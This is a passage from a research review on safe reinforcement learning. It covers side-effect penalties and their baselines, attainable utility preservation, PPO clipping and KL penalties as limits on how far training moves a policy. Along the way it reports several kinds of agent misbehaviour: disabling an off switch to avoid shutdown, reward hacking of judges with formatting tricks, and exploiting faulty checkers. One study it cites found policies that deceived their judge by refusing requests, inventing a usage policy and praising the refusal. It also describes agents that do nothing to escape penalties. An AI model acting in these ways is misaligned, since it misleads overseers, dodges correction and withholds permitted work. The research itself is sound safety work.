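Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Over five training runs, the car learned to earn roughly twice the reward of its starting policy and always stayed within the safety limit. In five simulated tasks where the backup had learned under slightly wrong physics, SOOPER also kept to the limits and did at least as well as every rival that did the same. However, the researchers assume in both the proof and the experiments that the agent can start afresh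 after each episode, and they leave learning from a single run without resets as an open problem.

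## Do penalties for side effects protect the world or preserve existing damage?

Cost limits, safe sets and budgets cover only the harms that somebody measures, which didn't include damage to the flower beds. Designers use side-effect penalties to cover harms they haven't thought to list, and count on the task reward to outweigh the penalty when a change is necessary. They also have to choose a baseline to compare the agent's surroundings with. If the baseline is a world that the agent has already damaged, the penalty gives the agent no reason to repair it.

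### Distance from a baseline

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the penalty in a general form:

training reward = task reward − β × *d*(*s*, *b*).

Here *s* is the state after the agent's latest action, *b* is the *baseline* state, *d* measures how far apart the two are, and β is a weight. Suppose one robot has to cross a room where a vase stands on the shortest path, and another has to make an omelette. With a suitable β, the penalty for breaking the vase outweighs the few seconds the first robot would save, but the penalty for breaking eggs doesn't outweigh the reward for the omelette.

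Researchers mainly discuss three baselines:

- The *starting state* is the state of the world when the agent began.
- *Inaction from the start* is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- *Stepwise inaction* is the state the world would be in now if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

Stepwise inaction on its own misses delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, it would have broken no matter what the agent did in the last step. Designers therefore add *rollouts*, which predict what will happen if the agent does nothing from then on. They compare a rollout that starts after the action with one that starts after the agent skips it.

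The simplest distance is how hard it is to get back to the baseline. This reaches its maximum after one irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the next. Krakovna and colleagues' *relative reachability* instead counts how many states the agent has put out of reach:

*d*(*s*, *b*) = average over all states *x* of max(reach(*b*, *x*) − reach(*s*, *x*), 0).

In a world without chance, reach(*s*, *x*) is γ to the power *n*, where *n* is the number of steps on the fastest route from *s* to *x*. If γ is 0.99, a state five steps away has a reach of 0.95, and a state the agent can never get to has a reach of 0. If γ is 1, reach is 1 for every state the agent can still get to, however far away.

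Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. In their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), the designers give the agent a set of extra reward functions, which may be random. Let *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) be the most future reward the agent could collect under the *i*th function after taking action *a* in state *s*. The penalty is

λ × (sum of |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, nothing)|) / (sum of *Qᵢ*(*s*, nothing)),

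where λ is the weight. Suppose there are two functions, worth 10 and 6 if the agent does nothing and 10 and 2 if it breaks a vase. The penalty for breaking the vase is then λ × 4/16. The agent never pursues these extra goals. The idea is that an action which spoils many arbitrary goals probably also spoils whatever the designers really want.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises gains in an agent's ability to pursue goals, as well as losses, to discourage it from disabling its off switch. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, disabling the switch increases the agent's ability to pursue every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would allow that. Operators also can't correct the habits of an agent they can't switch off.

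### Interference and offsetting

Krakovna and colleagues built small grid worlds to test whether the penalties themselves cause bad behaviour. In one, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal worth 50 points. The agent can reach the goal just as quickly whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. Knocking it off would be *interference*, which means stopping a change that others want. In the other world, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The agent might then undo its own useful work by putting the vase back, which is called *offsetting*.

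The table gives hidden performance for agents trained with relative reachability and a γ of 0.99, where 1 is the best possible score and 0 means interference or offsetting.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Starting state | 0 | High |
| Inaction from the start | Close to 1 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | Close to 1 | High |

A starting-state baseline counts eaten sushi as damage, so the agent stops a person from eating it. An inaction baseline compares the world with one where the agent never acted, and in that world the vase soon breaks. An agent that has rescued the vase therefore receives a small penalty at every later step, which it can end by letting the vase break. Stepwise inaction avoids both problems because the agent is penalised only once for each change.

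The researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one with the best hidden performance, which designers usually can't measure. Both failures still occurred, presumably because the agent loses nothing else by interfering or offsetting, so even a small penalty weight can produce them. With γ at 1, relative reachability no longer caused offsetting, since taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so gave the agent no penalty to escape.

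Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five similar grids. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, returning a rescued vase to the belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone.

| Penalty | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP (stepwise inaction) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
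| AUP from the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP with inaction from the start | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP counting only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

In these tests, relative reachability compared the world with how it would have been if the agent had done nothing from the start, and it counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and also counted gains. All the penalised agents in the table could predict nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their world. A version of AUP that had no model and compared only one step failed the off-switch test.

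AUP can also make an agent over-cautious. Reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode, after which the agent can't collect any of the extra rewards. The penalty for finishing is therefore λ, so finishing is worth 1 − λ. The tests above used a λ of 0.67. When λ was above 1, the agent never went to the goal.

### A tap left running

This invented example shows how each baseline treats ongoing damage. A cleaning robot needs one litre of water from a tank that contains 10 litres and that nobody will refill. In its first step, it opens the tap and fills its bucket. If the tap stays open, another litre runs down the drain in each of the four remaining steps, and the tank ends at 5 litres. If the robot closes the tap immediately, the tank stays at 9.

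Let the penalty be 1 point for each litre of difference between the tank and the baseline tank. This penalty ranks the outcomes in the same order as relative reachability would, because the robot can drain a fuller tank later but can't refill an emptier one.

When the baseline is the starting state, the penalty always measures the gap from 10 litres. Closing the tap leaves a gap of 1 litre for four steps, for a total penalty of 4 points. Leaving it open gives a penalty of 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14 points, so closing it lowers the penalty by 10 points. Using inaction from the start as the baseline gives the same result, because an idle robot would never have opened the tap.

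Stepwise inaction with rollouts compares the 9 litres left at the end if the robot closes the tap with the 5 litres left if it does nothing. The robot loses 4 points for closing the tap if the penalty counts all changes, as in AUP, and none if it counts only losses. It loses no points for leaving the tap open in either version. The robot already lost 5 points for the waste when it opened the tap, because that lowered the predicted final amount from 10 litres to 5. It doesn't get any of those points back by closing the tap.

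Suppose the operator restarts the robot after the first step, so that a new episode begins with 9 litres and a running tap. Inaction from the start now means letting the water run, and the baseline tank falls to 8, 7, 6 and 5 litres. If all changes count, closing the tap adds a penalty of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 points.

| Baseline | Closing the tap in the same episode | Closing it after a restart |
| --- | --- | --- |
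| Starting state | Saves 10 | Saves 10 |
| Inaction from the start | Saves 10 | Costs 10, or free if only losses count |
| Stepwise inaction | Costs 4, or free if only losses count | Costs 4, or free if only losses count |

The stepwise inaction baseline treats the damage as normal one step after the robot causes it. The baseline of inaction from the start does so whenever the comparison begins after the damage. The starting-state baseline always favours closing the tap, but it would also have the robot turn off a tap a resident was using to run a bath.

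If closing the tap carries no penalty but earns no reward, the robot has no reason to close it, and it will leave the water running if walking back would delay its next job. The fault is in the reward, so more exploration would not help. A penalty that counts only losses does not discourage repairs, but it also stops protecting the off switch.

Several published examples have the same structure. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that must open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under stepwise inaction with rollouts, the agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) describes a car that has accelerated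 towards a red light and a pedestrian. Hitting the pedestrian is now the default outcome, so the agent would probably be penalised for braking. The blog post *test cases for impact regularisation methods* describes a system that has built a working nuclear plant but not yet its safety features, and stepwise inaction gives it no reason to add them. These are arguments about incentives, and none of the three sources reports training an agent on its example.

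The delivery robot has a similar problem if the operator adds a side-effect penalty after the first week. Its wheels have already flattened the flower beds, so crossing the garden again does little damage compared with staying idle, unless the plants would have grown back. The robot would still get more reward by crossing the garden than by taking the road.

### Keeping future tasks possible

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 method returns to inaction from the start, but rewards the agent for keeping future tasks possible instead of penalising it for change. The program imagines that after the current task the agent will get another one in the same world, with a goal picked at random from all possible states. In a world without chance, the credit for a future task is

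γ to the power max(*n*, *n*′),

where *n* is the number of steps the agent would need to reach the goal from its current state, and *n*′ is the number it would need from the baseline state. The agent earns the average credit over future tasks, times a weight, in full when the current task ends and in small instalments before that.

The robot with the running tap now has a reason to close it. Suppose a future task needs 8 litres. The robot could do the task if it had stayed idle and kept 10 litres in the tank, or if it closed the tap at 9, but not if it let the tank fall to 5. The agent also has no reason to take the sushi. If it had done nothing, the person would have eaten the sushi, so *n*′ is infinite for any task that needs the sushi, and the credit is zero whatever the agent does. More generally, the method doesn't encourage interference, because max(*n*, *n*′) is never smaller than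 *n*′ and so no policy can earn more credit than doing nothing would.

The proof covers only environments without randomness. If a visitor knocks over a vase one time in ten, the agent should be compared with an idle agent under the same random outcome, and Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to arrange that outside a simulator.

The method was tested both without an extra reward and with a reward for being able to return to the starting state. The table gives the average number of incidents per episode after training. The last column shows results for a puzzle in which the agent collects two coins and may get up to two boxes permanently stuck.

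| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box cornered | Boxes stuck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks without a baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The reward for being able to return fails when the task itself requires an irreversible step, such as collecting a coin. The agent then loses that reward whatever it does, so the reward gives it no reason to avoid jamming the boxes. The exact version of the future-tasks method avoided every incident but ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. The neural network could handle that puzzle but left about one box stuck per episode.

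In worlds without chance, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability with a baseline of inaction from the start, so it has the same weaknesses. It doesn't help after a restart, when the running tap is part of the baseline. It also brings back offsetting, because the vase on the belt would have broken if the agent had done nothing. To deal with offsetting, Krakovna and colleagues suggest a task reward for every step in which the vase is whole, instead of a single reward for the rescue.

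*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) raises three objections to that suggestion. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the harm that comes with finishing the task. Many tasks have no clear point of completion, and an agent that is rewarded for as long as the vase stays whole has a new reason to avoid being switched off.

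Another option, from Krakovna's post, is to restart the baseline each time the agent receives a task reward, with a rollout at that moment to catch delayed harm. The cleaning robot would then do best to close the tap before collecting its reward for the full bucket. If it collected the reward first, the running tap would be part of the new baseline.

### When doing nothing is a bad standard

All the inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is a sensible point of comparison. Lindner and colleagues point out that for a car on a motorway, doing nothing probably means a crash. The 2018 relative reachability paper notes that on a winding road, where an idle driver would crash at any moment, an agent with a stepwise inaction baseline is not penalised for spilling coffee in the car. Rollouts have a related fault, because they assume that the agent does nothing after its current action. If a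 robot jumped, the penalty would be calculated as if it never prepared to land, even if it could land safely.

According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), work on side effects uses the baseline to measure impact and constrain behaviour, rather than to judge performance. But a penalty on all change still protects the world's initial condition, even if that condition was bad. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, a penalty on impact would discourage a chemical plant's controller from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even though it could do so at no cost. If the penalty counts only the mass of waste, the controller may also prefer to release a small amount of poison rather than a larger amount of oxygen.

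In some environments, nearly every action has large consequences. Moving around can eventually alter the weather, so the world after any action may look completely different from the baseline. If the penalty's weight is large, the agent does nothing, and if the weight is small enough to let it act, the penalty no longer distinguishes an ordinary change in the weather from a hurricane. The problem gets worse as the agent gets better at prediction, because it foresees more of the consequences of each action.

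Turner and colleagues suggest that designers start with a high penalty weight λ and lower it until the agent does something useful, so that the first working agent is also cautious. Lindner and colleagues reply that the range of good weights may be very narrow, and that lowering λ in fixed steps could skip it and turn an idle agent directly into a harmful one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces AUP's fixed weight with one that adjusts during use and guarantees a limit on the rate of violations. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) avoids the trade-off by ranking an AUP-style penalty above the task, so the agent may pursue the task only as far as the higher-ranked aims allow.

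### Tests in larger environments

*SafeLife* is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of living cells grow, move and die on a grid. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), the paper that introduced it, described relative reachability and AUP as needing more research before they could be applied to large, changing worlds. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli trained AUP agents on four SafeLife tasks. The agent earned points for building grey patterns or removing red cells. They measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green patterns, which didn't affect its score. AUP needed only one extra reward function, produced by a network that had learned to compress random views of the game into one number.

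| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The researchers also tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. In the three tasks where little changed by itself, the penalty limited side effects well, and in two of them it did better than AUP. In the task where new cells kept appearing, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing, which is consistent with the problems of using the starting state as a baseline in a changing world.

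AUP's results depended on the levels and settings. In further runs of the first task with the default settings, side effects fell only to just over half. Raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more conservative, and at higher values it stopped moving.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out that research on language models that use tools has mostly measured side effects in finished systems. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of all runs and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved their goal. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents did favours for other teams that could harm a team that wasn't present. A side-effect penalty reduced the share of these risky favours that did harm from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. It also reduced how often agents granted favours,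 from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, so the agents were safer partly because they did less. Reports of errors caused by earlier favours seemed to help agents keep granting favours while choosing safer ways to do them.

Recent work has not settled on how to treat repairs either. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses a stepwise inaction baseline and penalises only negative changes. Closing the tap would incur no penalty, but another part of the reward would have to give the agent a reason to close it.

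### Damage during training

Nearly all the evidence on baselines concerns what agents do once they have finished learning. In the 2018 experiments, agents trained for 10,000 episodes with steadily less random exploration, and the researchers scored the last 100. The 2019 AUP agents acted at random for the first 4,000 of their 6,000 episodes, and only their final policy was scored. The future-tasks results come from the last 1,000 episodes, after exploration had stopped. Every episode began with an undamaged world, so an agent could break thousands of vases while learning and still get a perfect score. Lindner and colleagues explicitly leave harm during exploration out of their critique. None of these experiments tests whether an agent keeps a harmful habit learned before the penalty began.

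Two sources show how a penalty affects learning. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues raised the penalty weight λ gradually from 0.001 to 0.1, so that the agent learned the task first and then how to do it with less damage. They explain that if the penalty is too large too early, the agent doesn't have time to adapt its policy and avoids the penalty by doing nothing. They also warn that AUP agents can still make serious mistakes during training. *RLVP* (2026), which penalises forbidden steps and rewards good outcomes, also describes agents that do nothing to avoid penalties, and calls this the "inaction trap". When the researchers trained agents on the penalty alone, task success fell to zero in every run.

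These methods also rely on exploration to identify what the agent might destroy. In the 2018 experiments, the agent learned from its own moves which states were reachable, and it treated any two states as unconnected until it had found a route between them. A state it had never discovered therefore added nothing to the penalty. The future-tasks agents assumed that doing nothing would leave the world unchanged wherever they had not yet tried it, so an agent that had never waited beside a running tap would predict that the tank would stay full. Combining a side-effect penalty with a strict limit on exploration could leave an agent free to destroy things it has been unable to learn about.

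## Do limits on how far training may move a policy keep its early flaws?

A side-effect penalty compares the agent's surroundings with a baseline. Similarly, clipping compares the agent's policy with its previous version, and the KL penalty compares it with the reference policy. Both limits are useful because a large update based on a small batch of experience can ruin a working policy, and a policy that moves far from its starting point may exploit mistakes in the reward that nobody anticipated. But they can also slow or prevent the correction of a flaw in the starting policy.

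### How clipping holds back rare actions

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a widely used training algorithm that relies on clipping. After the agent has acted for a while, PPO gives each action an *advantage*, *A*, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average. Let *q* be the action's new probability divided by its old one. Training maximises the average of

the smaller of *q* × *A* and clip(*q*) × *A*,

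where clip(*q*) equals *q* between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and stays at the nearer end of that range otherwise. A common value of ε is 0.2. If an action went well, training gains by raising its probability by up to a fifth, and gains nothing by raising it further. An action with probability 0.6 can therefore rise to 0.72 in one round, but an action with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012.

*Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) shows how this can trap an agent. In its example, the best of three actions earns 1 point, a mediocre one earns 0.5, and a terrible one loses 50. The agent initially chooses them with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, respectively. In a simplified version of PPO, it tries one action per round. A positive reward raises that action's probability by a fifth, and a negative reward lowers it by a fifth. The other two probabilities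 then change by equal amounts to keep the total at 1.

| Action tried | Chance | Best action's probability afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| Mediocre | 0.6 | 0.14 |
| Terrible | 0.2 | 0.22 |

The best action's expected probability falls from 0.2 to 0.176 after one round and, by their calculation, to about 0.001 after six. The agent comes to favour the mediocre action because it tries that action more often and because each success raises that action's probability by 0.12, compared with 0.04 for the best action.

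Their theorem gives a general condition. The best action's expected probability falls in every round if, at the start,

(best action's probability)² × number of actions < *M* − *N*,

where *M* is the sum of the squared probabilities of the other actions with positive rewards, and *N* is the same sum for actions with negative rewards. In the example, 0.12 is less than 0.32. An agent that starts with equal probabilities doesn't meet the condition, but Wang and colleagues point out that a bad start is hard to avoid when there are very many possible actions.

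The simplified algorithm uses only the sign of the reward, so a reward of 0.5 counts as much as a reward of 1. Full PPO compares each action's reward with the policy's average, and once the terrible action has almost disappeared, the mediocre one is below average. The theorem may therefore overstate the danger. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, PPO with random starting policies still got stuck on the mediocre action in three of ten trials, and in two of ten on a similar problem with continuous actions. Ordinary training without clipping found the best action, which suggests that clipping was responsible.

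Their fix widens the limits for rare actions by letting an action's probability change as far as it can while the whole policy stays within a set KL divergence of the old one. KL divergence measures how different two sets of probabilities are, and a rare action can grow several times over without changing the whole set much. If the limit is just large enough for an action at 0.6 to reach 0.72, an action at 0.2 can reach about 0.315 instead of 0.24, and one at 0.01 can reach about 0.06 instead of 0.012. In the three-action example, the best action's expected probability after one round would be about 0.196, which is still a slight fall. The theorem for the new method guarantees only that it does no worse than PPO, but in the experiments the new method found the best action in almost every trial.

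The new method earned more reward than PPO on five of six simulated robots, and on four it reached a target score in about three-fifths as many steps. Raising the limit, ε, to 0.6 for every action failed on most of the tasks, so the tighter limit was also useful.

### Looser limits for language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its policy gives each possible next token a probability. *DAPO* (2025), from researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, describes how clipping affected such a model as it learned to solve competition mathematics problems. The model's *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the possible tokens, fell quickly, and its answers to some questions became nearly identical. The upper limit held back tokens whose average probability was below 0.2, while a token at 0.9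 could rise to certainty in one round.

The researchers raised the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28, a change they call Clip-Higher. A token with probability 0.01 then needs at least 16 rounds to reach 0.5, instead of 22. They left the lower limit at 0.2, because loosening it would let training push rare tokens down to zero. Entropy stayed higher and the answers became more varied. This change raised the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 36 to 38. All the changes to the training method together raised it from 30 to 50.

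Loss of variety can stop learning completely. *DAPO* builds on GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If every answer gets the same reward, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. This should happen once the model has mastered a question, but it also happens when all the answers are wrong or all exploit the same scoring mistake. *DAPO* drops such questions from the batch and samples others, which saves computing time but doesn't help the model with the questions it always gets wrong.

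Other researchers soon adopted the looser limit. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that it helped retain entropy during long training runs, and *Part I* (2025) calls it widely used but notes that practitioners have no clear guidance on when to use it or how high to set it. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) reports that later methods vary the limits from token to token, but that there is still no systematic understanding of how they regulate entropy.

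A policy can lose variety even without clipping. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared four changes to the standard clipping limits. Raising the upper limit prevented entropy from collapsing, while loosening the lower limit caused the worst collapse. This agrees with *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which found that the two limits push entropy in opposite directions. Tightening the lower limit left entropy somewhat higher than the standard limits did. Removing clipping altogether left it even higher, but it still collapsed to some degree.

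The remaining pressure comes from maximising average reward, as *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues. A formula in Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, shows why. Suppose two answers to a question earn the same reward and currently have probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂. If the model has separate parameters for each question, ordinary training changes the logarithm of *p*₁/*p*₂ at a rate proportional to

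(*p*₁ − *p*₂) × (1 − *V*),

where *V* is the chance that the model's answer earns the reward. The likelier answer pulls ahead although it is no better, because the model samples it more often. The drift stops only when every answer earns the reward. An early favourite can therefore take over without any safety restriction, as the signal-ignoring agent in Suau and colleagues' maze did.

### Where a KL penalty leads

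A KL penalty counteracts this loss of variety by tying the policy to a reference, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. (The reference can also be a policy learned from recorded data.) Training maximises

average reward − β × sum over actions of *p*(*a*) × log(*p*(*a*)/ref(*a*)),

where *p*(*a*) is the new policy's probability for action *a*, ref(*a*) is the reference policy's, and β is the weight of the penalty. The sum is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. For a language model, an "action" here is a whole answer.

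The best policy under this penalty has an exact formula. Let *r*(*a*) be the reward, let *Z* be the sum of ref(*a*) × exp(*r*(*a*)/β) over all actions, and define

*p*\*(*a*) = ref(*a*) × exp(*r*(*a*)/β) / *Z*.

Rearranging gives *r*(*a*) = β log *Z* + β log(*p*\*(*a*)/ref(*a*)). Putting this into the quantity that training maximises turns it into

β log *Z* − β × (KL divergence of *p* from *p*\*).

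The first term doesn't depend on *p*, and the second is largest when *p* equals *p*\*, so *p*\* is the best policy. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) gives the full derivation.

For any two actions, the formula multiplies the reference policy's odds by exp(difference in reward/β). Suppose the reference policy chooses a flawed action 90 per cent of the time and a good one 10 per cent, and the rewards are correctly set at 0.8 for the flawed action and 1.0 for the good one. With β at 0.1, the odds of the good action are 1/9 × exp(2), or about 0.82 to 1, a probability of 45 per cent. The good action becomes more likely than the flawed one only when β is below 0.091.

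In the reverse case, the reference policy chooses the good action 90 per cent of the time, but a faulty reward gives that action 0.8 and the flawed action 1.0.

| β | Good action after a flawed start, with a correct reward | Good action after a good start, with a faulty reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 12% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 55% |
| 0.05 | 86% | 14% |

Lowering the penalty strength β from 1 to 0.05 raises the good action's share by 74 percentage points when the start is flawed and lowers it by 74 points when the reward is faulty. The right strength therefore depends on whether the designers have more reason to trust the starting policy or the reward. If both favour the flawed action, no value of β helps. The flawed action's share is then about 92 per cent with β at 1 and above 99 per cent with β at 0.05.

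The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual argument for keeping a policy close to the one it started from, called the reference policy. Developers often train with a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people would prefer. The reward model is most reliable for answers like those it learned from, which are typically close to what the reference policy produces. A penalty for moving away from such answers limits how far training can exploit the reward model's mistakes on other answers.

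The penalty especially discourages behaviour the reference policy rarely shows. Suppose the delivery robot's first-week policy takes the garden route 90 per cent of the time and the towpath 0.1 per cent. The towpath earns 1 point more, but β must fall to 0.147 before the best policy uses the two routes equally often. If the first-week policy never takes the towpath, its probability stays at zero for every β. The formula also assumes that training has found the best policy, but a robot that makes one towpath trip in a thousand may take a long time to discover the extra point.

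When a flawed action and a good one earn the same reward, the formula does not change their relative odds. Li and colleagues apply this to programs that check a language model's answers and sometimes accept wrong ones. At the optimum, training raises the share of accepted answers without changing the mixture of right and wrong answers among them, so the model inherits the reference policy's tendency to exploit the checker.

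### When training departs from the formula

Training often has a small KL penalty or none. A model also uses the same parameters for every question, so what it learns on one question affects the others. Li and colleagues studied this effect in a network of about 100,000 parameters, small enough for them to calculate the probability of every possible answer. The network learned to multiply single digits. For each of 64 problems, the checker accepted the right answer and one particular wrong one. Before reinforcement learning, the network answered correctly 44 per cent of the time, and about 13 per cent of its accepted answers were wrong.

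When each problem had its own wrong answer, training without a KL penalty reduced that 13 per cent to 2.5. Each wrong answer was accepted on one problem and rejected on the other 63, and because the problems shared parameters, the rejections also made it less likely on the problem where it was accepted. Raising β to 0.3 preserved the flaw that training without the penalty had largely removed. The mixture returned to that of the starting network, and accuracy fell from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent.

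When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, training on them could not correct it. At the researchers' standard learning rate, the average share of wrong answers ended slightly above its starting level, but the runs varied widely. At the next higher rate, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. Here training made the mixture of answers worse, so staying close to the starting mixture would have helped. The network is tiny, and the direction of these effects sometimes depended on the learning rate, so the percentages are weak evidence about large models.

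Models trained with a KL penalty can still lose variety. *ARMOR* (2026) found that they dropped some of the reference model's ways of reasoning, even though, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out, the optimal policy gives some probability to every action the reference policy allows. One reason is that the penalty for dropping a method is small. If the reference policy uses two methods equally often and the new policy uses only one, the KL divergence is log 2, or 0.69, so with β at 0.05 the penalty is only 0.035 points. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a real network may be unable to represent the optimal policy. With a small β, training then favours whichever reachable policy has the most answers accepted, even if it produces only a few different answers.

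A larger β also has a drawback. *PrAg-PO* (2026) trained models on mathematics with a β of 0.04, which delayed the collapse of training but gave substantially lower accuracy than the paper's method of varying the prompts. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) offers an explanation for the mixed results. Without a KL penalty, a model's outputs keep getting less varied. The penalty preserves variety and helps the model with new problems if the starting model is already capable, but it can hinder learning if the starting model is weak. *DAPO* left the penalty out, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway.

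### Tests against reward hacking

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced a widely copied test in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A strong model's ratings stand in for hidden performance. These ratings train a weaker judge, the judge's scores train a policy, and the strong model then rates the policy's outputs. As training went on, the judge's scores kept rising while the strong model's ratings began to fall. Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the strong model's ratings.

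Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their weaker judge was a 14-billion-parameter model that scored each answer from 0 to 9 without reasoning first. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on these scores with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All five versions hacked the reward in a similar way, as judged by the strong model. Çağatan and Zhao's agents also learned to hack their reward with a weight of 0.01.

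Such weights may be too small. Under the formula, with β at 0.1, an answer that gains 3 points by fooling the judge has its odds multiplied by exp(30), or about ten trillion. This is only a rough guide, because GRPO rescales scores before using them. A weight large enough to offset such a gain would also suppress most honest improvements of the same size.

Liu and colleagues also tried judges that reason before giving a score. Policies trained on these judges earned high ratings from the strong model by deceiving it. They refused the request, invented a usage policy that forbade it, and added a note praising the refusal. These runs had no KL penalty, so they don't show whether one would have helped. Because the policies fooled the model that stands in for hidden performance, tests of this kind may miss some reward hacking.

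Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that a KL penalty can help considerably. They trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. In some runs, a fixed rule checked the answer and its format. In others, a small language model, given the correct answer, judged whether the response was right. Without a penalty, the policies learned to fool this judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The table gives the percentage of test problems each model actually solved.

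| Training | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

The formula predicts roughly this pattern. The KL penalty protected the larger model when the judge was easy to fool, and held the smaller model back when the reward was mostly right and the starting policy solved only 3 per cent of the problems. The results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model come from single runs, but a difference between 1.9 and 55.5 is unlikely to be due to chance.

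### Alternatives to staying close

*Gradient regularization*, the method in the last row of the table, penalizes steep changes in reward rather than tying the policy to its starting point. The penalty is proportional to the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the average reward changes as training adjusts the network's parameters. This steers training away from narrow peaks, where a small change to the policy would lose a lot of reward. Ackermann and colleagues argue that such peaks are often mistakes in the reward. Two very similar answers should have similar true quality, so if an extra bracket raises the score sharply, the score is probably wrong.

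They also compared the methods on general instructions, using a learned reward model and tuning the strength of each penalty. A 3-billion-parameter model beat a set of reference answers 44 per cent of the time with no penalty, 53 per cent with a KL penalty and 59 per cent with gradient regularization. The proof supporting gradient regularization covers continuous actions, not text. The method also can't detect a mistake that forms a broad plateau, which a judge might create by overrating every kind of refusal.

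*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly argues for restricting the direction of change instead of the distance. A KL penalty discourages every departure from the reference policy, including improvements. The paper's method weakens updates only where the reward model is unreliable. On a summarising task, its peak true reward was higher than with any KL weight the researchers tried.

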